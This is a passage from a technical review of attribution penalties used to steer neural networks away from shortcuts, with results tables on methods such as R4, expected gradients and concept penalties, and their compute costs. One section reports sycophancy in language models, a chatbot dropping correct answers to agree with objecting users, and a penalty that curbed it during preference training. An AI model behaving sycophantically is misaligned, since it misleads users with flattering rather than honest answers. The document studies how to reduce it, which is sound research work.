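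They then scored how strongly attribution maps highlighted the square. The input-gradient penalty reduced this score from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. The score therefore fell most, proportionally, for the attribution that was penalised. But accuracy had fully recovered, so Grad-CAM and LIME may be wrong to highlight the square in some of the remaining cases.

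On skin lesions, none of the six methods improved accuracy over the uncorrected network's 88.4%, but most reduced the highlighting of the patches in at least some maps.

### Penalising the largest nearby gradient

An input-gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training examples. The method R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", extends the penalty to a neighbourhood of each example. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the loss is

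task loss + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The change ξ therefore moves only the irrelevant features, by a total distance of less than ε. The penalty is the maximum length of the gradient with respect to those features within this range.

This is useful because it limits how much the irrelevant features can change the output. Let δ be the maximum. By the gradient theorem, moving the irrelevant features from x to x + m ⊙ ξ changes the output by the integral of the slope along the line. The slope never exceeds δ and the distance is less than ε, so the output changes by at most δε. If the penalty reaches zero, changing the irrelevant features within the range does not affect the output.

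The paper derives a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), from a Taylor expansion. Its proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivative, which is false. For example, the slope of sin(100x)/100 never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The argument from the gradient theorem does not need this assumption, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

The earlier toy function, which is steep between ¼ and ¾, shows how R4 differs from an ordinary gradient penalty. At x₁ = 1 the gradient is zero, but an R4 penalty with ε above ¼ reaches the steep part, where the slope is 2. EG also evaluates gradients away from the training examples, but it averages them along lines to other examples, where all features change together. R4 keeps the relevant features fixed and uses the worst case, so positive and negative slopes cannot cancel.

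Finding the maximum is intractable for large networks, so the paper uses three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, as in an adversarial attack. Both may miss the maximum and underestimate the penalty. Cert-R4 computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible gradient, so it overestimates the penalty. However, the printed formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes from its value at x, not how large it is. In a linear model this change is always zero, even if the model relies entirely on the shortcut, so the formulas do not fully match the stated objective.

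The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group of test examples the network handles worst:

| Dataset | No penalty | Input-gradient penalty | Best earlier method | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin images, planted squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
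| Film reviews, planted names | 0.1% | 64.7% | not run | 74.0% | 83.0% | not run |
| Skin images, real patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

(The best earlier method combines the input-gradient penalty with a limit on how much the output may change when the irrelevant features change. In the film reviews, the word "spielberg" opened every positive training review and "jonah" every negative one.)

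Cert-R4 clearly led on the two image tasks with planted squares. On the real patches, its lead of 0.6 points over the earlier method was much smaller than its standard deviation of 9.2. Cert-R4 also lost accuracy quickly when the network's size changed, and the paper did not use it on the larger pretrained networks. Adv-R4 was the best choice for those networks. On a set of ImageNet photographs with marked backgrounds, Adv-R4 raised a score for sensitivity to the object relative to the background from 48.5 to 68.5 and kept accuracy at 99.1%.

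The paper does not compare R4 with IG or EG. The closest comparison is a penalty on gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, which did about as well as the ordinary gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST (85.3%). This result may not apply to EG, because noise around a single image covers a much smaller part of the input space than EG's lines between images.

Three of these studies applied the input-gradient penalty to lesions with real patches, with different results. AUC fell sharply in the study by Rieger and colleagues, and accuracy barely changed in the one by Friedrich and colleagues. In the R4 experiments, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, while the average over the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. The results differ partly because the studies used different measures, and a network can improve on the group that the shortcut harmed while getting worse on the others. The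 same penalty succeeded on planted squares in all three studies.

### Penalising regions that suffice for the prediction

The method in *Where Not to Learn* (February 2026) asks which parts of an image are enough for the prediction. It divides the image into 50 regions and gives each set S of regions the score

F(S) = p(S alone) + 1 − p(image without S)

where p is the probability of the correct class. If a region alone gives a probability of 0.7 and the image without it gives 0.4, its score is 0.7 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.3. A greedy search picks the region with the highest score, then repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most, up to ten in total.

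Two penalties compare the chosen regions with a mask of the object. If the first region lies outside the mask, the deviation loss is its score, here 1.3. For each later region outside the mask, the redundancy loss is the resulting increase in the score. If the second region raises the score to 1.5, it adds 0.2. Regions inside the mask add no penalty, and neither do background regions that contribute nothing to the score. Training uses these penalties only at every tenth step, and only for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. It also holds the chosen regions fixed when it computes derivatives, so it needs only ordinary backpropagation through the masked images.

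This method gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning for all three networks on both datasets. The gains ranged from 0.4 points for a vision transformer on ImageNet-S to 14.7 for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, though the input-gradient penalty did almost as well there (55.7% against 55.9%).

The paper also includes two controls that use the same masks only to edit the training images, by removing or swapping their backgrounds. The new method's average accuracy over the six comparisons was slightly higher, at 68.6% against 67.6% and 67.4% for the controls, but at least one control beat it in three of the six.

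These tests used ordinary validation images, in which any background shortcut still predicts the label. They cannot show whether the network would stay accurate if the shortcut stopped predicting the label, and the paper does not claim that it would.

The paper extends the method to an AI agent that operates a phone, with the correct button as the mask. The agent clicked correctly in 89.2% of test tasks, compared with 84.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.7% after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would mean 58, 55 and 57 correct clicks. With one training run per method, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

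### Who finds and marks the shortcut

All these experiments rely on someone having already identified the shortcut. Erion and colleagues object that it can be hard to say whether each feature should matter.

A penalty on one shortcut can leave others untouched. In the skin images, Rieger and colleagues noticed that about 13% of malignant lesions and 5% of benign ones had a ruler beside them. The networks trained with and without the CDEP penalty both used the ruler as a sign of cancer, because nobody had marked it for the penalty. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* acknowledges that suppressing one shortcut may even increase reliance on another. But training can also reveal a hidden shortcut. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches, the attribution maps led them to notice dark corners in some of the photographs.

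Marking every example by hand is often unnecessary. Ross and colleagues built a toy task with two rules that fitted the data equally well. They could switch the network from one rule to the other by marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them. In the comparison of six methods, the input-gradient penalty needed a few dozen marked images to overcome the grey squares. R4 worked with marks on 20% of the training examples, and Cert-R4 lost accuracy on Decoy MNIST only when no examples were marked.

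Such results need a control without marks, because weight decay can produce a similar effect. With weight decay fixed in the R4 experiments, the older methods' worst-group accuracy hardly depended on how many examples had marks. The paper suggests that weight decay may have produced much of the improvement in earlier studies. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST and failed when all the marks were missing, so its success there depended on the marks.

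Software can also make the marks. Rieger and colleagues divided each skin image into segments and marked those whose colour differed strongly from typical light skin. This was quick, but it could miss patches close to skin colour and might mark healthy dark skin. The second kind of error is more harmful. In the R4 experiments, marks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed relevant features, while marks that were too small did little. The paper advises developers to prioritise the quality of the marks over their number.

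Ross and colleagues also proposed a method that doesn't require a person to mark misleading features. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another network to avoid them, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered normal accuracy, but in the last round some networks began to use the squares again. The method only produces a series of networks that use different evidence, and an expert still has to choose among them.

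Penalizing a known shortcut isn't always the right choice. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the networks wrongly rated 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 22% of white ones. Hiding race changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, because other features differ between the groups. Training the network to give race more importance lowered them to 39% and 20%. These differences are small given that there were five runs, but they are the opposite of what a developer who marked race as irrelevant would expect.

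## Whether a lower attribution means the model relies less on the feature

Developers use an attribution penalty to change which features a network relies on, but the penalty directly lowers only the computed attributions. Training might produce weights that give a feature low attributions while the output still responds to it. The penalised attributions alone can't show whether this has happened, so researchers need other evidence.

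### What a zero attribution can hide

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what any complete and linear attribution method can reveal about a model. The paper defines Integrated Gradients (IG) as an average over a distribution of references, so the theorem covers expected gradients (EG).

Suppose a test uses only a feature's attribution to decide whether a model's output responds to small changes in that feature around one input. The theorem limits two worst-case probabilities, that the test reports no response for a model that does not use the feature and that it reports a response for a model that does respond. Their sum is at most 1. A coin flip already reaches that limit, with ½ for each, so no test based on the attribution is better than guessing in the worst case.

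For example, suppose a model has one feature, the input is 0.5, and the references 0 and 1 are equally likely. By completeness, the attribution is the output at 0.5 minus the mean output at 0 and 1. Model A rises from −1 to 1 as the feature goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and is flat elsewhere. Its output at 0.5 and its mean reference output are both 0, so the attribution is 0, even though the slope at the input is 10. Model B stays at 0 between 0.4 and 0.6 and falls to −3 at both references. Its attribution is 3, even though small changes to the input have no effect. Neural networks are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with any behaviour at the references, and therefore with any attribution.

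The theorem is only a limited objection to attribution penalties. It concerns small changes around a single input, whereas EG compares the input with references that may be far away. Model B does use the feature in that comparison. A penalty also adds up attributions over the whole training set. If the data include the points 0 and 1, model A has attributions of −1 and 1 there, so a squared penalty detects its reliance on the feature. In a linear model, zero attributions across varied data prove that the model ignores the feature, but this is not guaranteed for networks in general.

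Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks for each dataset, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded strongly to that feature. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

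### Attributions that change when the prediction does not

Attributions can also change greatly when neither the image nor the prediction visibly does. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog so that its attribution map looked like that of a cat photograph. They searched for an altered image x̃ that minimises

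‖h(x̃) − h_target‖² + γ · ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and x is the original image. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. They ran the search on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods, including IG. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals and had maps close to the targets. No predicted class changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

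The cause is curvature. The input gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If that surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this change in direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth function when computing the explanation largely restored the original maps, but the explanation then describes a slightly different network.

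They did not test EG. Averaging over many references may make EG's maps harder to manipulate, but they also manipulated the maps of IG, which averages gradients along a line.

The search resembles training with an attribution penalty, which also moves attributions towards a target while a second term preserves the outputs. Training has far more freedom because it changes the weights instead of the pixels. Plausibly, then, training can also change a network's attributions without changing much about how the network makes predictions.

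### Training for stable attributions

One response is to make stability part of the training loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, use the original image x as the reference and a slightly altered image x′ as the input, and attribute the change in the loss to the pixels. Their first objective, IG-NORM, is

loss(x) + λ · max over x′ near x of Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x′)|

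where IG here explains the loss instead of a class score. Each training step first searches for the nearby image with the largest total, then updates the weights to reduce it.

Completeness links this objective to adversarial training, which trains a network on the nearby images where its loss is highest. Without the absolute values, the attributions add up to loss(x′) − loss(x). With λ = 1, the objective is then the largest loss near x, which adversarial training minimises. But large attributions can cancel in that sum. If one pixel has an attribution of +5 and another has −5, their sum is 0, while the sum of their absolute values is 10. A second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the sum of absolute values to the adversarial loss.

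To test stability, they attacked the attributions of correctly classified images while preserving the predictions. They then measured how many of the most important pixels stayed the same, using the top 1,000 for photographs of flowers and the top 100 for the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST:

| Training | Flower accuracy | Flower overlap | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST overlap |
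|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 55.9% | 85.7% | 46.1% |
| IG-NORM | 85.3% | 64.7% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 66.3% | 85.4% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement on the flowers came with adversarial training alone, while the attribution term contributed more on Fashion-MNIST. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) later raised the Fashion-MNIST overlap to 81.5% at the same accuracy.

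However, the optimisation did not work well. On handwritten digits, the attribution term was still 10 to 20 times as large as the ordinary loss when training stopped. Chen and colleagues also found training unstable in deeper networks, and suspect that the second derivatives the method needs are the cause.

The learning rate, an ordinary training setting, can have a similar effect. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that large learning rates lead to networks whose outputs curve less with respect to the input. They measured how far a small attack could turn the attribution map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). For ResNet-50, trained from scratch on ten ImageNet classes, a larger learning rate reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit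 penalty on the input gradient did about as well, with 0.11 and 84%, but took roughly four times as long. A study that claims a penalty makes attributions more stable should therefore tune the learning rate equally well for the network without the penalty.

The improvement often did not extend to attributions based on attention weights, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input. So the stability of one kind of attribution is weak evidence that another is stable.

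A model can also have stable attributions and still rely on the wrong evidence. The model f = x₁ has the same input gradient everywhere, so no attack can change the gradient, but the model relies entirely on x₁ even if x₁ is a shortcut. In one comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues, replacing the activation functions after training gave ResNet-50 a perfect stability score of 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that robust attributions need not be correct. They suggest that training for stability may help remove shortcuts, but did not test this.

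If a penalty lowers a feature's attribution at a training example but the attribution is still large for nearby inputs, the low value is little evidence that the model relies less on the feature. For features that someone has marked as irrelevant, R4 addresses this by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example.

### Text classifiers trained on human rationales

A more direct check is to penalise the attributions from one method and see whether those from other methods change too. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) did this with classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. Annotations in the training data mark the words that justify each label, called the rationale. The penalty is the average absolute difference between the attributions and these marks, so it falls as the marked words receive more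 of the attribution.

They applied the penalty to three attribution methods in turn. Top-layer attention uses only the last layer's attention weights, while attention rollout combines the weights from all layers. Gradient × input multiplies each input value by its gradient, which is like taking a single EG sample at the input with a reference of zero. They used other methods only as checks, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network.

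The first four columns of results give the probability, in percent, that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so 50 is the level of chance. The last column is the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, averaged here over four collections of reviews from other sources. Each figure is based on 15 training runs:

| Penalised attribution | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | DecompX | F1 on new data |
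|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention, weighted sum | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradient × input, weighted sum | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Gradient × input, strict limit | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

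With the usual weighted sum of task loss and penalty, the attention penalty raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6, while the other three scores in the table barely changed. A transformer can raise its attention score this way without changing which words it relies on. Its lower layers can copy information from unmarked words into the positions of marked ones, and the last layer then attends to those positions. The penalties on rollout and gradient × input barely changed even their own scores. These methods depend on every layer, which makes their penalties harder to satisfy by such a shortcut, and the training settings had been chosen for classification quality.

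In a second set of runs, they minimised the task loss under a strict limit on the penalty, close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the penalty alone. When the limit applied to rollout or gradient × input, the attributions from all the other methods also moved towards the rationales. This is much better evidence that the networks relied more on the marked words. But these networks also became worse at classifying reviews from both the original source and new ones. When the limit applied to attention, the attributions from most of the other methods still hardly changed.

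The F1 scores on new data support the same conclusion. They rose slightly under the weighted sum, when there was little sign of a change in the evidence the network used, and fell when that evidence did change. The small gains came largely because fewer training runs did badly on new data, so the penalty may have acted as a general regulariser. A developer who saw only the attention maps and the better F1 score would probably have wrongly concluded that the network had learned to use the marked words.

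EG depends on the whole network, so an EG penalty should be harder to satisfy without changing what the network relies on than a penalty on top-layer attention, but this is not guaranteed. Under the strict limit, training with gradient × input improved the gradient × input score by 31 points but the DecompX score by only 7. The study also covers only one network and one task, and the marked words may omit useful evidence, which would explain why relying on them more reduced accuracy. Penalising a single known shortcut is a weaker constraint than matching a target for every word.

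### Penalties on concepts inside a network

Some features have no fixed place in the input. The background of a photograph can cover any pixels, and a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users is not a list of words. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore penalise the attributions of concepts in a network's internal activations. Let z be the list of activations at some layer, s(z) the output that the rest of the network computes from it, and v a direction of length 1 along which the activations change with the concept. The penalty is

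Ω = average over examples of ν(z, v)²

where ν measures how much s depends on the concept. They compare seven measures. In the definitions below, a is the activation along v, the number that states how strongly z contains the concept. The last column applies if the output is linear, s(z) = w · z + b:

| Measure | Definition of ν | Value for a linear output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of s along v | w · v |
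| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies of z | w · v |
| Gradient × activation | Slope times a | a(w · v) |
| Integrated Gradients | a times the average slope between 0 and a | a(w · v) |
| Deletion | Change in s when 0 replaces a | a(w · v), apart from the sign |
| Noise | Change in s after adding a random number ξ to a | ξ(w · v) |
| Shuffle | Change in s when another example's value a′ replaces a | (a′ − a)(w · v) |

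Shuffle is the closest to EG, because it compares each example with another one from the data. Unlike EG, it changes only the concept and leaves the rest of z alone.

For a linear output, every measure is w · v times a factor that doesn't depend on w. Squaring and averaging therefore gives c(w · v)², where the constant c is positive if the concept varies in the data. For Shuffle, c is twice the variance of a, which matches the EG penalty on a linear model with one reference per example. So all seven penalties are zero exactly when w · v = 0, which means the output doesn't depend on the concept.

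They also lead to the same trained models if the activations are fixed and some model that ignores the concept reaches the lowest possible task loss. That model has a penalty of zero, so its total loss equals the lowest task loss, and no model can have a lower total. Any other model with the same total must also have the lowest task loss and a penalty of zero. This holds for every positive penalty weight λ, but not for a penalty on the gradient of the loss, because that gradient is zero whenever the model fits the data perfectly.

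The main test used Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, the background always matched the kind of bird, so the network could fit the labels equally well using either one. To find v, Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations. This requires some extra images, but not the birds' labels. The test set showed 256 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and the network was scored on its accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

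Training all layers of DINOv2, a large vision model, with a penalty at its last layer gave worst-group accuracies between 93% and 97.7% across the seven penalties, compared with 51.6% without a penalty. Applying the penalties at an earlier layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%. These results are averages over three runs. Every test bird appears on both backgrounds, so the test changes the feature itself, and the results are good evidence that the network relied less on the background.

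The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of measure when the activations were fixed. In one comparison, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when v was the average difference between backgrounds, and only about 80% when v was the direction that a logistic regression used to detect the background. A detector gives little weight to directions in which the activations also vary for other reasons, even if the concept changes them too. But the penalty has to act along the direction in which the activations move when the background changes.

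Another test used a language model to look for the shortcut in a vision network trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The shortcut was the chest drain, the usual treatment, which is visible on X-rays and perfectly predicted the label in the training images. The language model picked out the network's features that looked irrelevant to the disease. In several cases, penalties based on its choices raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the level reached with balanced training data. Each group contained only 25 test patients, so small differences between methods mean little.

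### Sycophancy in language models

Fel and colleagues then applied the penalty to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They asked a model multiple-choice questions, objected to its answers and counted how often it changed them. The model changed its answers more often as it went through preference training, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. But another language model judged fewer than 1% of the training replies to be sycophantic, and more of these were worse replies than better ones. Removing suspicious examples therefore helped little.

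They penalised the gradient × activation attribution of a sycophancy direction, computed on the margin by which the model prefers the better reply. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with penalty weights between 0.1 and 1. The result is less certain for the largest model because its sycophancy had risen less.

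On this task, the Shuffle and Noise penalties reduced sycophancy only by giving up the benefits of preference training, much as a lower learning rate did. Shuffle had been the best measure at the earlier layer on Waterbirds, so although the measures agree for a linear output, they do not agree in large networks. The test again measures behaviour rather than attributions, by counting changed answers. But the rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish a model that resists wrong objections from one that also ignores correct ones.

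### Removing a concept or removing its use

Several of these measures are products, so they are zero if either factor is zero. For example, let b be −1 for a land background and 1 for a water background. Suppose the early layers represent the background with the activation a = e · b, and the output is c · a. The gradient with respect to a is c, so gradient × activation is c · e · b, and the average squared penalty is (c · e)². Training can bring the penalty to zero by setting c to 0, which stops the output from using the background but leaves it in the activations, or by setting e to 0, which removes it from the activations.

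Both solutions make the output ignore the background, so testing the output can't distinguish them. The difference matters if the network needs the concept for another purpose. For example, a chatbot should still recognise that a user disagrees, even if that alone should not change its answer. A penalty on the gradient alone equals c², so changing e doesn't reduce it.

EG on raw inputs avoids this ambiguity, because training cannot change the factor x − x′. Text is a partial exception, because EG is usually computed on lists of numbers that encode the words, and training often adjusts those numbers.

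More generally, training against an internal measurement can make that measurement less informative, so its value after training needs confirmation from other tests.

### Checks that a study should report

The most direct check is to change the feature and record the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated evaluations over attributions for questions of this kind, and testing one known shortcut this way takes little computation. The changed inputs should be realistic, like the birds on two backgrounds, because a network may respond to an unnatural edit for unrelated reasons. Where realistic changes are impossible, comparison with a control edit helps. Fel and colleagues steered one classifier of chainsaw photographs towards the saw and another towards the wood, then masked each region and compared the effect with that of same-sized masks elsewhere. Masking the saw lowered the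 first classifier's score by about 63%, while masking the wood raised it slightly. Masking the wood lowered the second classifier's score by about 75%, and masking the saw hardly changed it.

An attribution method that was not used in the penalty can show whether the network has only learned to satisfy the one that was. This second method should depend on the whole network, and one such method may not be enough. When Ferreira and colleagues penalised attention with the weighted sum, the score from one of their checking methods rose from 59.0 to 64.5, while the score from DecompX stayed the same. Even agreement between several methods is indirect evidence, because none of them involves changing the input and observing the result.

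Accuracy on new data matters most when the feature no longer predicts the label in that data. On other new data, accuracy can improve because of ordinary regularisation, and controls such as random marks help to rule this out.

The original EG experiments include only some of these checks. Erion and colleagues tested their image networks on noisy photographs and looked at several kinds of attribution map, but in the survival experiment they relied on attributions alone to show that the network used few features. A direct test would swap the values of the low-ranked features between patients and measure how much the predictions change.

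## What attribution penalties cost in time and memory

An attribution penalty adds computation to every training step that uses it. The amount depends mainly on how many gradients are needed to compute one attribution, which ranges from one for a plain input gradient to several hundred for Integrated Gradients (IG).

### Counting the work in one training step

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and the forward pass requires one matrix product per layer. Training adds two more per layer to compute the gradients with respect to the layer's input and its weights. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), each of these takes as much computation as the forward product. An ordinary training step therefore requires three equally large products per layer for each example.

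Expected gradients (EG) adds six products per layer for each reference: one for the forward pass on the blend, one for the input gradient, and four for the second backward pass. A step with k references therefore costs 3 + 6k products instead of 3, so the ratio of 1 + 2k from Etmann's count still holds when the weight gradients are included. IG repeats the same work at every point on its line, so its number of points takes the place of k:

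| Penalty | Gradients per example | Cost relative to an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 2 to 2.5 |
| EG, 1 reference | 1 | 3 |
| EG, 10 references | 10 | 21 |
| IG, 20 points | 20 | 41 |
| EG, 32 references | 32 | 65 |
| EG, 100 references | 100 | 201 |
| IG, 300 points | 300 | 601 |

The input-gradient penalty takes less computation than EG with one reference because it reuses the forward pass on the training example. Actual running times can differ from these ratios because a graphics card computes many products in parallel, and small networks rarely use its full capacity.

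Fel and colleagues point out that for a penalty on a single feature or concept, software can compute the slope in that direction during one forward pass, which avoids the second backward pass. By the count used here, this saves no matrix products, because the forward pass then carries two signals and the backward pass has to go back through both. This method also gives only one slope at a time, so it doesn't suit a penalty that compares all the pixels of an image.

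Training must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them. An attribution penalty increases memory use because training must also keep the intermediate results of the gradient computation. Rieger and colleagues estimate that this more than doubles the memory even for the simplest gradient penalty. Processing all k references at once multiplies the added memory by k.

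A developer could avoid that multiplication by first computing the attributions without keeping the intermediate results, then using them to work out how strongly the penalty depends on each attribution. The software can then process the references one at a time, repeating the gradient computation for each. This takes eight products per reference instead of six, but needs memory for only one reference.

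### Training times with Integrated Gradients

Liu and Avci timed their comment classifier, a small convolutional network, on one V100 graphics card. Training took 1 minute without a penalty, 6 minutes with an IG penalty that used 10 points, and 30 minutes with 50 points. The count above would give 21 and 101 minutes, or two extra minutes per point, but each point added only about half a minute. They saved some work by not passing the penalty's gradient on to the word embeddings, and ordinary training of such a small network probably left much of the card idle. Training time still grew almost in proportion to the number of points. The penalised networks also reached their best performance in later epochs than the ordinary one.

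Searching for the penalty weight λ multiplies the training time. Liu and Avci tried powers of ten between 1 and 10⁸. At 30 minutes each, nine runs take four and a half hours, compared with one minute for a network that needs no λ.

Training takes much less time if the penalty is applied only at the end rather than throughout. Erion and colleagues did this in their work on gene activity, training for 120 ordinary epochs and then five with the penalty. If each penalised epoch takes as long as 21 ordinary ones, the five take as long as 105 ordinary epochs, and the whole run takes less than twice as long as it would without the penalty.

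### The dispute over CDEP

Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP, which needs no double backpropagation, as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient-based methods. Their own measurements on Decoy MNIST, with batches of 64 images, show no such advantage:

| Training | Time per epoch | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 s | 0.027 GB |
| Input-gradient penalty | 11.2 s | 0.046 GB |
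| CDEP | 17.1 s | 0.068 GB |
| EG penalty | 17.8 s | 0.046 GB |

CDEP was barely faster than EG and used about 50% more memory. EG took 3.8 times as long as ordinary training, somewhat more than the 3 times expected with one reference. Rieger and colleagues caution that these ratios will change with network size and batch size.

The CDEP paper's claim that EG was too slow concerned the skin images, for which it used VGG-16, a much larger network. The experiment froze the early layers and trained only the fully connected layers at the end. This speeds up CDEP greatly, because its decomposition of the activations never changes in frozen layers and can be computed once per image and stored. EG uses a new random blend of images at each step, so it has to run the frozen layers again each time and send the gradient back through them to reach the pixels.

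Erion and colleagues repeated the comparison with the published CDEP code but trained all of VGG-16. This time, EG ran faster than CDEP and needed less memory. It nearly matched the input-gradient penalty in speed and memory use, though all three methods were slower than ordinary training. The batches contained only four images, the most CDEP could fit on the card, although the other two methods could fit more. Erion and colleagues trace the earlier result to the frozen layers and stored values, and suspect that Rieger and colleagues may also have used more references than necessary.

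The two results are compatible because they concern different cases. CDEP probably takes less time and memory if a developer trains only the last layers and penalises a few groups of features, as Erion and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires a network for which someone has written the decomposition rules. EG takes less time and memory when the whole network is trained, and far less when the penalty needs an attribution for every feature. One gradient provides all of these attributions, but CDEP needs an additional forward pass for each feature. That would mean 118 passes for the survival data and 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

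### Exact attributions from one gradient

Hesse and colleagues reduce the cost by changing the network instead of the sampling. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by the same number:

f(αx) = α · f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α · ∂ᵢf(αx) = α · ∂ᵢf(x), and dividing by α gives

∂ᵢf(αx) = ∂ᵢf(x)

The slope is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to x. IG with a reference of zero averages the slope over this line, so the average is simply the slope at x:

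IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x)

The function min(x₁, x₂) has this property. At (5, 1) its gradient is (0, 1), and multiplying by the input gives (0, 1), which matches the earlier IG attributions. If the output instead grows as αᵈ, the formula has an extra factor of 1/d. For example, x₁x₂ has d = 2, so at (2, 3) the products of input and gradient are (6, 6) and the attributions are (3, 3).

Many ReLU networks have this property once their bias terms are removed. A bias is a constant that a layer adds after its matrix product. The matrix product scales with its input, and so does average pooling. ReLU and max pooling do too, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the signs of values or their order. A stack of these layers therefore also scales with its input. A layer with a bias does not, since α(wx + b) is not αwx + b.

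A network without biases can represent fewer functions. It cannot represent min(x, 1), the standard example of saturation, which stays flat after x = 1. Doubling the input to such a network always doubles the output, so the output cannot level off along a line from zero unless it is zero along that whole line.

This method also avoids two problems of EG penalties. It has no sampling bias because it doesn't use random sampling. Each ReLU unit stays either active or inactive along the whole line, so there are no kinks between the reference and the input whose movement the penalty's gradient could omit. The attributions can still jump when a change in the weights switches a unit at the input itself. Smooth activation functions would help with these jumps, but they generally lack the scaling property.

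Hesse and colleagues trained three image networks on ImageNet with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses:

| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Removing biases reduces accuracy slightly for VGG-16 and raises ResNet-50's error from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth. Without biases, the attribution from a single gradient differed from a numerical estimate of integrated gradients by at most 1.2% on average, compared with 79% to 98% in the ordinary networks.

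Removing the biases also made AlexNet's predicted class insensitive to contrast. Multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies all the class scores by 0.3, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Ordinary AlexNet became much less accurate as the contrast fell.

The reference is always zero, and the output there is also zero. Erion and colleagues had standardised the survival data, so zero represents a patient with average values for every feature. A network without biases must give this patient a 50% chance of survival, whatever the true rate. The experiment could not detect such an error because AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

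### What more references buy

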